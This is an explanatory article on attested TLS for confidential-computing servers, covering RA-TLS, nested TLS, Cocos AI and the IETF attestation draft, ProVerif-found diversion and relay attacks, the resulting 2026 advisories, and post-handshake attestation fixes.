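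Knauth and colleagues recommend that long-running servers generate a new key from time to time, each with a new quote and a certificate that expires soon. This limits the damage from a stolen key only if the hardware's signature covers the expiry date. *Attested TLS Protocol Redesign for Scale and Performance*, from Flashbots, which runs blockchain trading services in confidential VMs, describes a later variant that does this by hashing the validity period together with the public key. A thief then can't extend the period, but the client still depends on the VM's clock having been right when the software chose the dates.

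Flashbots had used a protocol that required a new quote for every connection, but stopped using it for some services because it was too slow. On Google's cloud, generating a TDX quote took about 39 milliseconds. Two simultaneous requests took almost exactly twice as long, because all the confidential VMs on one host share a quoting enclave. At that rate, a host produces about 25 quotes a second, so if a hundred clients connect at once, the last one waits nearly four seconds. Checking a quote took only about half a millisecond once the client had cached Intel's certificates. Clients of those services can no longer tell exactly how old a quote is, a tradeoff Flashbots accepts.

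### Whose server is it?

A client can't learn from a self-signed certificate who operates the server. If the approved software is public, anyone can rent a machine with TDX, run the software and produce a quote with the right measurement. The lawyer would then know what software receives her contract but not which company houses the machine, even though she has to trust that company not to attack the hardware. Attackers can exploit this by diverting a connection to another machine with a genuine quote.

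The usual remedy is a certificate authority that vouches for the domain name. Knauth and colleagues propose that such an authority sign the certificate containing the attestation extensions. The server could request this certificate automatically through ACME, a protocol in which the authority checks that the applicant controls the domain before issuing a certificate. They also suggest giving the enclave an intermediate authority's key so it can sign its own certificates.

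Flashbots' *The Evolution of Remote Attested TLS* reports that most certificate authorities refuse to sign certificates with custom extensions. Many developers therefore sign their own certificates or run a private authority. They can also get an ordinary certificate for the attested key and send the quote separately. Niemi also describes an arrangement in which the authority itself checks the evidence before issuing the certificate. The client then sees only the authority's conclusion and has to trust its check.

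A public certificate authority's signature shows that whoever controlled the domain when the certificate was issued endorsed this key. The authority can check this better than a client could, for instance by looking up the domain's address from several places on the internet. The domain owner can also publish a DNS record that restricts issuance to one ACME account, and the VM can keep that account's credentials private.

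A domain can have several valid certificates with different keys, so an attested certificate for a domain doesn't make every connection to that domain attested. On each connection, the client has to compare the key in the certificate with the key it found in a quote.

Certificate authorities also make it harder to keep keys short-lived. If the server generates a new key at each start, it has to wait for a new certificate before it can serve anyone. An outage at the authority, a fault in the domain records or a limit on the number of certificates can keep it offline. Flashbots was particularly worried about security fixes, because it has to restart all its machines at once after applying them.

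The server can avoid this by keeping its key across restarts. Knauth and colleagues mention sealing, in which the enclave encrypts the key so that only an enclave with the same identity can decrypt it. But a thief can use a long-lived key for longer, and if the identity is the enclave's measurement, a software update makes the sealed key unreadable. If the enclave instead holds an intermediate certificate authority's key, it can certify short-lived server keys, but the intermediate key is still long-lived, and anyone who steals it can certify their own keys.

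Flashbots separates the two functions by running one TLS connection inside another. The outer connection uses an ordinary certificate for the domain. Its private key belongs to the domain owner, who can keep it outside the TEE and reuse it across restarts. The client then starts a second handshake inside that connection, in which the server presents a short-lived certificate with a quote. This certificate's private key exists only in the VM. A proxy that holds the domain's key can therefore decrypt the outer connection but not the inner one.

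Flashbots found that the second layer added a handshake of about 0.35 milliseconds, on top of the first handshake's 0.6, and cut throughput on a 512-kilobyte transfer by 15 percent. Delays this small hardly matter for a service that needs several seconds to summarise a contract.

### A new quote for each connection: Cocos AI

For the quote to cover a client's nonce, the server must receive the nonce before it sends its certificate. By then, the client has sent only the ClientHello message, which contains its key share. Miladinovic and colleagues put the nonce in a standard field of this message, the server name. A client normally uses this field to name the website it wants, so that a machine hosting several sites can choose the right certificate. A Cocos AI machine runs only one service and doesn't need this information.

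The client writes its 64-byte nonce as 128 hexadecimal characters and appends ".nonce". On the server, Go's TLS library reads the field and calls an application function to choose a certificate. Cocos AI's function creates a new certificate instead. It decodes the nonce, generates the key pair, requests a quote over the SHA3-512 digest described earlier, and puts the quote in a certificate extension whose number identifies the hardware platform. The library then sends this certificate and signs the handshake with the new key.

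As with RA-TLS, neither side needs a modified TLS library. Edgeless Systems used the same method in its product Constellation, where the client also sets the server name to a random nonce, according to the documentation, *Attested TLS (aTLS)*.

The client gets a new quote for each connection. The key is used only for that connection, so someone who steals it a day later can't do anything with it. However, every connection has to wait for the hardware to produce a quote, and the Cocos AI command-line client opens a new connection for each command.

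Putting the nonce in the name field also has drawbacks. The nonce takes 128 characters, but domain names allow at most 63 between dots. Miladinovic and colleagues warn that proxies or future TLS libraries that check the field's format might reject such connections. The library also can no longer use the field to determine which domain to expect in the certificate. Their published client code checks the certificate's signature and dates but not its domain name. In *Securing Trust*, Djukic explains the same configuration and warns developers not to copy it unless they write their own full certificate and name checks.

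Cocos AI also has a mode that uses a certificate authority. The server puts the quote into its certificate request, and a private authority copies the quote into the certificate. Because the quote contains a nonce specific to one connection, the authority has to issue a new certificate for every connection, which a public authority would be unlikely to agree to.

The digest covers the key that signs the handshake, but not the key shares. The design therefore depends entirely on the private key staying in the VM. Sardar and colleagues showed how an attacker who obtains that key in time can relay the quote. Oina and Miladinovic report in *Beyond the Identity Crisis* that version 0.9.0 of Cocos AI instead exchanges the quote after the handshake and includes a value derived from the session.

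### Handshake extensions and the TLS identity key

TLS lets an application add information to the handshake by attaching extensions to certain messages. Each extension can hold up to 64 kibibytes of data, but a computer may only answer with an extension that the other side has already sent. By 2022, OpenSSL offered an interface for adding extensions. Walther and colleagues used it to build RATLS without modifying OpenSSL, so the obstacle that Knauth and colleagues had expected no longer applied to this library. RATLS has nearly the same name as Intel's protocol but makes its quotes during the handshake.

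In RATLS, the client attaches a nonce to its ClientHello message. The server requests a quote that includes the nonce and the server's public key, then attaches the quote to its Certificate message, which TLS 1.3 encrypts. The server can also attach its own nonce and ask the client for a quote in the same way. RATLS adds no round trips because the nonces and quotes travel with messages that TLS already sends.

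A client that reconnects soon after closing a connection can present a ticket from the earlier session and skip most of the handshake, including the Certificate message that would carry a quote. Walther and colleagues' server therefore adds two random secrets when it issues a ticket. The client seals one and the server seals the other, so each can recover its secret only while running the same software as before. On reconnection, each side sends the secret it sealed instead of a new quote, and the other side compares it with its own copy.

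RATLS is one research team's library. For clients and servers from different companies to work together, somebody has to standardise the messages. Tschofenig, Sheffer and colleagues (2026), in *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*, proposed a standard at the IETF, known there as draft-fossati-tls-attestation. They call the key that signs the handshake the TLS identity key. When the lawyer's client asks an outside verifier for an appraisal, the exchange runs as follows:

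1. The client gets a nonce from the verifier, together with a list of the types of evidence that the verifier understands.
2. It sends both to the server in a new ClientHello extension.
3. The server selects a type and asks an attestation service in the TEE for evidence that covers the nonce and the identity key.
4. It sends the evidence in the Certificate message and signs the handshake with the identity key in CertificateVerify.
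5. The client forwards the evidence to the verifier, receives a verdict and, if it is favourable, checks the signature with the attested key.

The other designs put the hash of the key directly in the quote, whereas Tschofenig and colleagues split the evidence into two linked tokens. The hardware's platform token covers the measurement of a small key service inside the TEE, and this service issues a key token for the identity key. The client uses the platform token to identify the key service and the key token to identify the key that the service protects. This design suits platforms that manage keys in a dedicated component, but the verifier has to check both tokens and the link between them.

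The draft has two modes. In the attestation-only mode, the evidence replaces the certificate. In the combined mode, the server also sends an ordinary certificate, which must contain the identity key. Tschofenig and colleagues recommend the combined mode for normal applications. In this mode, if a flaw in a whole class of hardware lets an attacker forge evidence, the attacker still needs a certificate for the domain.

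The draft is inconsistent about whether the combined mode links the certificate to the attestation. The main text requires the TEE to hold and attest the certificate's key. An appendix on design choices describes the same mode as a certificate alongside a platform token, with no cryptographic link between them, and lists the linked version as not yet covered. Without the link, the proxy described at the beginning could present its own certificate with the TEE's evidence.

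The draft also allows the TLS software to run outside the TEE if the identity key stays inside. In that case, the TEE signs the handshake on request, while software under the operator's control derives the session keys and can read all the traffic. Tschofenig and colleagues note that their protocol alone shows only that the TEE has the identity key. The lawyer's client must therefore use the measurement to check that the whole TLS endpoint runs inside the TEE.

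A server that supports the extension but shares no evidence type with the client must abort the handshake. A server that doesn't know the extension ignores it and completes a normal handshake, so the client has to abort if it finds no evidence.

The draft also supports the passport model, in which the server reuses one signed verdict on many connections without a nonce. The client's policy then sets how recent the verdict must be, much as in RA-TLS.

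Sardar and colleagues reported relay attacks on the draft, and Tschofenig and colleagues later withdrew it, on 23 July 2026. *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (Sheffer and colleagues, 2026) continues the approach.

| Design | What the software commits to | When it requests the quote | Change in the server | Change in the client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RA-TLS | Public key | At start-up and whenever the key changes | Creates a certificate with the evidence in extensions | Adds a certificate-checking function |
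| Nested TLS (Flashbots) | Public key and validity period | Before the handshake, at each renewal | Adds an inner TLS layer with short-lived certificates | Adds an inner TLS layer and a checking function |
| Cocos AI, first design | Public key and nonce | During each handshake | Creates a key and certificate for each connection | Sends the nonce as server name and replaces the standard certificate check |
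| RATLS | Public key and nonce | During each full handshake | Adds handshake extensions through the library's interface | Adds the same extensions and checks the quote |
| draft-fossati-tls-attestation (withdrawn) | TLS identity key and nonce | During the handshake, or earlier in the passport model | Needs TLS software with the new extensions, and a key attestation service | Needs TLS software with the new extensions, and a verifier |
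| Cocos AI from version 0.9.0 | Public key and a value derived from the session and the nonce | After the handshake | Answers a request for evidence on the open connection | Requests the evidence and computes the same value |

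## How can a valid quote end up on the wrong connection?

A client can accept a genuine quote and still send its data to the wrong machine. In a diversion attack, the connection ends at the machine that produced the quote, but the client meant to reach a different one. In a relay attack, one machine produces the quote and another receives the data. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and several co-authors found both attacks by modelling attested TLS protocols in ProVerif.

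ProVerif is a tool that searches a simplified model of a protocol for attacks. *Misbinding Raw Public Keys to Identities in TLS* (2024) explains that the attacker in this model controls the network and can read, change and insert messages. The model treats signatures and encryption as secure, so the tool looks for errors in the protocol's logic. The researcher states each security goal as a rule about events, for example that whenever a client finishes a handshake with server S, S took part in that handshake. ProVerif tries to prove the rule for every possible sequence of messages. If it can't, it often produces a sequence that breaks the rule. The researcher can also give the attacker a particular secret and check which goals still hold.

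### Diversion: the right software on the wrong machine

Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, examined RA-TLS and draft-fossati-tls-attestation, the IETF draft. They concluded that both protocols replace the goal of TLS, a certified server identity, with the goals of attestation. In the model, the evidence takes the place of the certificate, so the client never learns from anyone it trusts whose server has answered. An attacker can use this as follows:

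1. The lawyer's client opens a connection to the model service and sends a nonce.
2. The attacker, who controls part of the network, routes the connection to another machine. That machine has a genuine TEE and runs the same approved software.
3. The other machine sends a fresh quote for its own attested key and signs the handshake with that key.
4. The client finds a valid signature chain, the right measurement, its own nonce and a public key that matches the report data. It accepts the connection.

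The attack works the same way with RA-TLS, except that there is no nonce. Neither version requires a stolen key or a forged signature. Every check succeeds because the quote and the connection belong to the same machine.

*Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing*, an earlier presentation by Sardar, Moustafa and colleagues (2025), reports the formal result that server authentication fails in version 8 of the IETF draft under the usual assumptions of confidential computing. This is a modest goal because it covers only the client's side. Sardar (2025) points out that Gavin Lowe's "weak agreement", a standard definition of authentication, also requires the server to agree on the client's identity. A server that doesn't ask its clients to authenticate cannot meet that definition, so testing only the client's side makes sense for attested TLS.

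The lawyer's loss depends on the machine that receives her contract. If its TEE is intact and the approved software keeps prompts secret, the machine's owner can't simply read the contract. But the lawyer never chose this owner, and he could attack the hardware. In slides on RA-TLS, Sardar (2025) distinguishes diversion within a data centre from diversion to a different one. Only diversion to a different data centre necessarily puts her contract in another building. For services that store data, diversion causes harm even if the TEE is intact, because a customer could reach a stranger's copy of her bank's software instead of her bank.

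An attacker who has broken one TEE and extracted its attestation key can do more damage, because they can sign a quote with the approved measurement while running their own software. Sardar and colleagues conclude that a single compromised TEE anywhere in the world could break the security of all attested TLS connections. This applies to clients that accept the compromised platform and don't check who runs the server. A client that also requires a certificate for the service's domain is harder to attack, provided that the certificate and the quote cover the same key.

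That condition is hard to meet because the server sends only one CertificateVerify message in a TLS handshake, and that message proves possession of only one private key. A server with separate certified and attested keys can use only one of them to sign it. Designers must either have a single key both certified and attested or add a message in which the server proves that it holds the second key.

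The diversion findings influenced how the IETF organised its work. Sardar (2026) reports that work on attested TLS moved from the TLS working group to a new group called SEAT (Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport), the first IETF group with formal analysis in its charter.

### Relay: a quote from one machine, a connection to another

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, studied designs that request the quote during the handshake. ESORICS, a European security conference, accepted their paper for 2026. They started from a version of the earlier model in which they had already repaired diversion, so the attacks they found would remain after that repair. The model's description of TLS comes from a ProVerif model that Bhargavan, Blanchet and Kobeissi published in 2017. It assumes that the attester is always the server and that every handshake is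 a full one with Diffie-Hellman.

Their attacks fall into two groups that require very different things from the attacker. If the report data contains only a nonce, he can forward the client's nonce to a genuine TEE and pass back the quote, as the proxy did in the lawyer's example. The TEE works as designed, and no secret has to leave it.

If the report data contains the server's public key, the attacker can still forward the quote, but the client now expects a handshake signature made with the matching private key. The attacker must get that key first:

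1. The attacker obtains the private half of the attested key from a genuine TEE.
2. The client opens a connection, which reaches the attacker.
3. The attacker answers with his own key share and gets a quote for the stolen key from the TEE. If the design uses a nonce, he forwards the client's nonce.
4. He presents the public key and the quote, then signs the handshake with the stolen private key.
5. The client accepts and now shares its session keys with the attacker.

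Adding a nonce to the public key doesn't help, because the TEE gives a fresh quote to anyone who requests one, including the attacker. In their presentation, Sardar and colleagues mention two ways the private key could get out: somebody provisions it from outside at run time, or a vulnerability in the code leaks it. Their later draft adds a third possibility, that an attacker guesses the key because it was generated with bad random numbers. The attacker doesn't have to defeat the processor's memory encryption in any of these cases.

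### Seven ways to fill the report data

To compare the designs, the three researchers asked how much of a TLS session each quote is tied to. TLS derives its secrets in stages, and later stages depend on more of the handshake. With H for a hash of the listed messages and f₁, f₂ and f₃ for derivation functions, their model contains:

- Early exporter = f₁(H(ClientHello))
- Handshake secret = f₂(gˣʸ, H(ClientHello, ServerHello))
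- Application secret = f₃(gˣʸ, H(ClientHello, …, server's Finished))

The early exporter is a value that software can derive before the server replies. In this model, an eavesdropper can compute it too, because the ClientHello travels unencrypted. The handshake secret gives the keys for the rest of the handshake, and the application secret gives the key that would encrypt the lawyer's contract.

For each level, the goal has the same form. Let q be a quote, and let s and s′ be secrets of the level in question:

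For all q, s, s′: Client(q, s) ∧ Server(q, s′) ⇒ s = s′

The security goal is that if a client accepts quote q in a session with secret s, and a server issued q in a session with secret s′, then s and s′ are equal. In a successful relay they differ, because the client has a session with the attacker and the TEE has a different one. The researchers call the goal G1 when s is the Diffie-Hellman secret gˣʸ, G2 when it is the client's handshake key, and G3 when it is the client's application key. G3 implies G2, and G2 implies G1, because two parties that share a later secret must also have had the same inputs to the earlier ones.

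The results, as given in the draft by Sardar and colleagues, are:

| Content of the report data | G1: Diffie-Hellman secret | G2: handshake key | G3: application key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Client's attestation nonce | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Early exporter | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Server's public key | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | Holds | Fails | Fails |
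| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Attestation nonce, server's public key and early exporter | Holds | Fails | Fails |

The TLS nonce is the random value in every ClientHello, while the attestation nonce is a separate value that the client sends for the quote. Cocos AI's first design and Edgeless Systems' Contrast combine the attestation nonce with the server's public key. Version 6 of the IETF draft used all three ingredients in the last row.

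A public key and a nonce both fail G1 in the table, but an operator who uses only a nonce has a much more urgent problem than one who uses a public key. A nonce fails even if every key is safe, whereas a public key fails only because the threat model allows the attacker to have the private key. Without that key, he could not sign a handshake that contains his own key share.

The early exporter improves the result, probably because it stops the attacker from using the quote in a session of his own. To get a quote with the right exporter value, he must forward the client's ClientHello unchanged, including the client's key share. The TEE encrypts the quote with keys that depend on the secret behind that key share. The attacker doesn't know that secret, so he can't extract the quote. But the exporter is fixed before the server replies, so it can't cover anything in the reply.

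A quote in the server's Certificate message also can't contain a hash of the application secret, because that secret depends on all messages up to the server's Finished, including the Certificate message. The quote would have to include a value computed from itself. A design that attests during the handshake can therefore reach G3 only with another assumption, typically that the server's private key stays secret. Sardar and colleagues say more cautiously that G3 "may not be possible" without additional assumptions. Their proposal for attesting during the handshake reaches G1 and G2 but not G3.

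In March 2026, Sardar (2026), in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation and Proposed Solution in Post-handshake Attestation*, asked the internet's research group on cryptography whether G2 is good enough. By July, he and his two co-authors had decided that it was not, because the client uses its handshake key only to encrypt its own Finished message, while confidential data travels under the application key. They identify the core problem as tying evidence to a server that hasn't yet authenticated itself. The server sends the quote before it has signed anything, so if its later signature turns out to be worthless, the design has no other protection.

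The threat model also includes weak hash functions and weak Diffie-Hellman groups. Sardar and colleagues state that the published advisories don't depend on these, but their statement doesn't cover every failure in the table. The results for the early exporter matter less in practice if they depend on cryptography that a modern client would refuse.

### From a model to security advisories

The researchers told a vendor about the relay attack on 7 October 2025. Cocos AI published an advisory on 23 March 2026, and the flaw appeared in the public CVE list of vulnerabilities three days later. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, it affects Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX. The description, which CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697* reproduces, says an attacker may be able to extract the temporary TLS key used during attestation. Since the quote covers this key but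 not the channel, the attacker needs only the key to relay or divert the session.

There was no patch at the time. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* lists measures that reduce the risk but don't remove it: up-to-date firmware, strict checks of every field in the quote and, where the deployment allows it, attestation in both directions with certificates from an authority. Cocos AI's developers accepted the finding, and Miladinovic and colleagues describe it in their own account of the design. Later versions exchange the quote after the handshake.

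More advisories followed over the summer. The draft by Sardar and colleagues lists these, with scores on the ten-point CVSS scale:

| Date in 2026 | Publisher | Subject | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 March | Cocos AI | Relay with an extracted TLS key | 7.8 |
| 26 March | CVE list | The same flaw, as CVE-2026-33697 | 7.5 |
| 29 July | Edgeless Systems | Relay attacks on Contrast | 7.4 |
| 16 August | Cocos AI | Quote accepted for the wrong session on Intel TDX | 9.1 |
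| 16 August | Cocos AI | Missing report data accepted on AMD SEV-SNP | 9.1 |
| 24 August | Edgeless Systems | Policies that miss some substituted software images | 9.0–10.0 |
| 3 September | Privasys | Quotes not tied to the TLS session (five advisories) | 7.4 each |
| 6 September | Privasys | Diversion | 7.4 |
| 6 September | Privasys | Change between check and use | 6.3 |

These flaws are of several kinds. The two advisories that Cocos AI published in August concern faults in its client's checks. The second one from Edgeless Systems concerns which software the client's policy allows, so a better link between quote and connection would not have prevented the flaw. The five from Privasys, which develops software for enclaves, are closest to the formal result. A day after publishing them, Privasys archived its code for attestation during the handshake and moved to attestation after it. The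 Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, had archived its own trial implementation in July. In September the researchers still considered Contrast and Meta's AI service vulnerable.

They also use the scores to argue that attested TLS is one of the weakest parts of confidential computing. In their comparison, CVE-2026-33697 scores 7.5, the same as Heartbleed, a notorious bug in OpenSSL. Published attacks on the hardware and firmware score lower, such as BadRAM at 5.3 and Fabricked at 5.9.

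The comparison is weaker than it looks. According to the CVSS record in OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), the attack is highly complex and requires local access and some privileges, whereas anyone on the internet could exploit Heartbleed. The Cocos AI flaw has a high score because of what happens once the attacker has the key, which he might get through an attack like BadRAM. WireTap and TEE.fail, which are also in the researchers' list, have no score, although both recover secrets by tapping the memory hardware. The list therefore reflects how companies classify flaws as well as how dangerous the flaws are.

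### Is the TEE already lost if its TLS key leaks?

Some in the industry consider the relay attack less serious than the scores suggest. Anjuna, which sells confidential-computing software, accepts the finding but objects to the headlines about it. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* argues that the researchers broke a particular protocol construction, not the hardware or attestation itself. This is consistent with the formal models, which assume that the hardware signs quotes correctly.

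*TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for organisations to endorse their own machines, goes further and sets aside all key theft except by physical attack. It argues that bugs in the server program are outside a TEE's scope, and that known flaws in the platform's trusted parts show up in the quote, so a client can refuse the machine. It also argues that an unknown flaw compromises the TEE itself, which makes a discussion of TLS moot, because an attacker who can take the TLS key out of protected memory could take the lawyer's contract too.

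This argument works best for Cocos AI's first design, which generates a new key for every connection. The attacker has to forward the nonce to a TEE, wait for it to generate a key, extract that key and sign the handshake before the client times out. An attacker who can do this can probably also read prompts from the same memory.

But the attacker doesn't have to break the TEE that the client wants to reach. If the client doesn't check the server's identity, he can extract the key from any machine whose quotes the client accepts, including one he owns. The lawyer's contract is therefore at risk even if her provider's servers are flawless and carefully guarded. *TEE Anchor* addresses this by having the client check that the machine belongs to an organisation it trusts.

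Other designs keep a TLS key for longer, so a leaked key can do more harm than the breach that exposed it. In 2014, the Heartbleed bug let attackers read small pieces of a server's memory, which sometimes included its private key. An attested server with the same bug would still have the expected measurement until somebody removed the buggy version from the list of approved software. An attacker could read a few fragments of its memory but not control the VM, and with luck he might find part of one client's prompt. If he found the TLS key instead, he could impersonate the server from an ordinary computer and read the full prompts of every later client he managed to redirect.

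*TEE Anchor* is right that such a bug lies outside what the hardware promises. The lawyer wants to know where her contract ends up, though, and for that a leak in the server program counts as much as one in the processor. How far the damage spreads depends on which key got out:

| Leaked private key | Clients at risk | End of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| TLS key made for one connection, quote with nonce | One client, if the attacker is fast enough | When the connection attempt ends |
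| TLS key used since start-up, quote without nonce | Every later client that the attacker can redirect | When clients stop accepting the old quote |
| Reusable TLS key, new quote with nonce each time | Every later client that the attacker can redirect | When the real server stops using the key |
| Attestation key | Clients of any service that accept the platform and don't check the server's identity | When clients reject the platform |

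The nonce matters in the third row because the attacker needs the genuine TEE to keep issuing quotes for the stolen key. If the operator notices the leak and restarts the server with a new key, the attack stops.

A leaked TLS key therefore means that something inside a TEE has already gone wrong, but the damage may spread beyond that TEE and may continue after somebody repairs it.

### What does an attacker have to hold?

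The two formal analyses ask whether a protocol meets a goal against a given attacker. Gu and colleagues turn the question round and ask what an attacker must obtain to carry out an endpoint-substitution relay, such as the proxy's, against each design. They name three resources:

- T is the ability to pass the client's check of the service's identity. For an ordinary web service, this is the private key of its certificate.
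- R is access to a running TEE that the client's policy accepts. R₀ stands for ordinary equipment without a TEE.
- B is a copy of the secret that lets the attested server receive data, such as the private half of the attested key.

The first proposition covers attackers who have a suitable TEE:

T ∧ R ⇒ successful relay

An attacker who can pass as the service and use an accepted TEE succeeds if his setup passes all the client's checks and he can read the request. A rented TDX machine running the approved software passes the checks but normally keeps the request from him. He must also have broken that TEE, have found approved software that reveals what it receives, or be attacking a design in which the TEE only has to supply the quote. Designs whose quotes contain only a nonce are in this last group. The genuine service can then serve as the accepted TEE, and anyone who can connect to it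 can use it that way.

The second proposition covers attackers with an ordinary computer:

T ∧ R₀ ∧ B ⇒ successful relay

An attacker who can impersonate the service and has copied the receiving secret does not need a TEE if that secret is enough to reproduce the receiver elsewhere and a suitable quote still applies to the new connection. If the quote must contain a fresh nonce, the attacker can get such a quote from the genuine server.

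Both propositions give sufficient conditions and don't rule out other attacks. They also assume that nobody can forge a quote, so they don't cover an attacker with a stolen attestation key.

#### RA-TLS without a certificate authority

Anyone can create a self-signed certificate, so T is always available to the attacker and drops out of both formulas. The first proposition then requires only an accepted TEE whose requests he can read, which is the harmful form of the diversion attack. The second requires only a copy of the server's TLS key, since he can carry out the rest of the attack on his own computer.

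The attacker can therefore succeed either by breaking one TEE of the right type, anywhere, or by stealing one key from the server he wants to impersonate. Changing keys frequently makes a stolen key less useful but does not protect against a broken TEE.

#### RA-TLS with a certificate authority

If a certificate authority signs the certificate for the attested key and the client requires the right domain name, the easy form of diversion no longer works. An attacker with a broken TEE of his own now also needs T.

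The second proposition gives a less comfortable result. The authority has certified the same key that the quote covers, so whoever steals it gets the service's identity and the receiving secret together. Gu and colleagues write this as T ⇒ B, which reduces T ∧ R₀ ∧ B to

T ∧ R₀ ⇒ successful relay

The attacker needs one private key and an ordinary computer, as he did without the authority. He may also have more time to use the key, since Gu and colleagues classify the certified key as long-lived and the self-signed one as periodically renewed.

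How much this matters depends on whether the key has ever been outside the TEE. If the software generated it inside the TEE and never exported it, stealing T is as hard as breaking into the TEE, and the shared key is a tolerable risk. But many companies copy their certificate keys to load balancers and backups. If the operator loaded such a key into the TEE, an intruder can steal one of the other copies without breaking into the TEE.

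An attacker might also trick the authority into certifying a new key, for example by briefly taking over the domain's records. He then has T without B, because the new key is not the one in the genuine server's quote. To use the new certificate he needs a quote for his own key, so by the first proposition he must have an accepted TEE that he can read. Here the quote adds protection that an ordinary certificate lacks.

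#### Separate keys

Gu and colleagues recommend designs in which an attacker who steals the service's credential doesn't also get the receiving secret. Their comparison includes TNG, an open-source gateway that can carry an application's ordinary TLS connection inside an attested tunnel, much like the nested connections that Flashbots uses. It also includes designs that tie the quote to the current session's key share, which is one of the repairs for relay attacks. The table applies the two propositions to these designs.

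| Design | Needed besides an accepted TEE that the attacker can read | Needed with an ordinary computer | How long the attested secret stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| RA-TLS, self-signed | Nothing | Copied TLS key | Until the operator renews it |
| RA-TLS with a certificate authority | Service credential | Copied TLS key, which is also the service credential | Long-lived |
| RATLS | Service credential | Copied TLS key, which is also the service credential | Long-lived |
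| TNG with a nested TLS connection | Service credential | Service credential and copied tunnel key | Until the operator renews it |
| Quote for the current key share | Service credential | Service credential and the secret behind that key share | One session |

The developers of TLSLatch, a product of the kind in the last row, made this comparison and chose criteria by which their product does well. The criteria are still reasonable, because an intruder who has copied a certificate key from a load balancer has everything he needs to attack RA-TLS with a certificate authority, but only half of what he needs to attack the last two designs.

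Even the last row doesn't protect a client whose policy accepts a TEE that the attacker can read. If the attacker also holds the service credential, he can make that TEE the endpoint of the client's connection. The TEE then generates its own key share and gets an accurate quote for it. The client can prevent this only by being stricter about which machines and software it accepts.

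## Can the quote be tied to one session?

If a quote covers only the server's public key and a nonce, an attacker with a copy of the private key can relay the quote. Several newer designs therefore add a value to the quote that changes with each connection, which the software in the TEE takes from its own connection with the client.

Such an attacker has one connection with the lawyer and another with the real TEE. He has to send the lawyer his own key share, so the two connections have different handshake messages and different secrets. Her client checks for a quote for the first connection, but the TEE issues one for the second. He could make the connections match by passing both key shares through unchanged, but then he wouldn't know the resulting secret and couldn't read the contract.

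This works only if the TEE never puts a session value supplied from outside into the report data. The attacker is at one end of the lawyer's connection, so he knows all its secrets. If a program in the TEE accepted session values from callers, he could submit the one her client expects, whether it was secret or public.

Tying the quote to a session doesn't prevent diversion, so the client still needs a certificate or some other proof of whose server it has reached.

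### Attesting after the handshake

After a TLS handshake, both ends can derive further values from its secrets with a function called an exporter. The application supplies a label and a context of any bytes, and gets back a value that only the two ends of this connection can compute. In TLS 1.3, the value depends on the shared secret and on every handshake message up to the server's Finished.

Sardar proposes putting an exported value into the report data. With n for the client's nonce, K for the public key that the server used in the handshake, and L for the length of the output:

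E = TLS-Exporter("attestationRD", n, L)

report data = H(K ‖ E)

The server also needs a message in which to send the quote, and TLS 1.3 has none for a server that wants to authenticate itself again after the handshake. Exported authenticators, which Nick Sullivan specified in 2022 as RFC 9261, fill this gap. They repeat the authentication messages of the handshake over the finished connection:

1. The client and server complete an ordinary handshake, in which the server signs with the private half of K.
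2. The client sends an authenticator request, with n in a field called the certificate request context.
3. The server computes E and requests a quote over H(K ‖ E).
4. The server sends a second Certificate message, which contains the quote and a certificate for a long-term key.
5. It sends a second CertificateVerify, a signature with the long-term key over another exported value, the client's request and the new Certificate message.
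6. It sends a second Finished, a checksum whose key is a third exported value.
7. The client computes the same three values and checks everything before it sends the contract.

An attacker with a copy of K's private key gets a quote over the exported value of his own connection to the TEE. The lawyer's client computes a different value for its own connection, so it rejects the quote.

The second signature also lets a server with separate attested and certified keys prove that it holds both. It proves that it holds the attested key during the handshake and the certified key afterwards.

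The client can repeat the request later on the same connection, which helps when a connection stays open for days. The disadvantage is an extra round trip before the client can send anything confidential. Weinhold, Sardar and colleagues measured the effect on an AMD SEV-SNP machine in *Separate but Together* (2025). Attesting in sequence more than doubled connection setup time compared with plain TLS when the network delay was at least 10 milliseconds in each direction.

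Sardar was still working on the formal analysis of his proposal in March 2026. He also asked the internet's research group on cryptography whether it recommended a computational proof. Unlike a ProVerif analysis, this kind of proof bounds the attacker's chance of success in terms of how hard the underlying cryptography is to break.

### Cocos AI's redesign

Attestation after the handshake already exists in products. Sardar (2025), in *Insights from Formal Analysis of Attested TLS Protocols*, places SCONE, a platform for running applications in enclaves, in this category. Cocos AI adopted the approach in version 0.9.0, after the relay attack on its first design. Oina and Miladinovic give the new report data as

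H(K ‖ TLS-Exporter(label, n))

which has the same form as Sardar's proposal. The client no longer disguises its nonce as a server name but sends it in the certificate request context. The developers also dropped support for versions of TLS before 1.3 on attested connections.

Oina and Miladinovic call this "Level 2" binding, the level of the client's handshake key, and describe it as the state of the art for attestation during the handshake. But in their message diagram, the server requests the quote after the handshake. A TLS 1.3 exporter also covers all the messages that go into the application secret, so the design seems to reach the third level, which they list as future research.

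They also describe Cocos AI as "formally bound", but present no formal analysis of the new protocol. Their claim that someone who extracts the TLS key can no longer relay the quote is better supported. This holds in practice only if the client makes the comparison correctly, which the clients in Cocos AI's August advisories did not do.

### TLS+RA and the Diffie-Hellman secret

Weinhold and colleagues wanted to avoid the additional round trip. Their protocol, TLS+RA, produces the quote during the handshake, as soon as both ends have computed the Diffie-Hellman secret. The client sends its nonce in an extension of the ClientHello message. The TLS software in the server's TEE then computes what they call a linking hash:

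linking hash = H(ClientHello, ServerHello, gˣʸ)

The server puts the linking hash in the report data and sends the quote in an extension of the Certificate message. The client has the same three inputs and recomputes the hash. The nonce is part of the ClientHello, so the formula doesn't include it separately.

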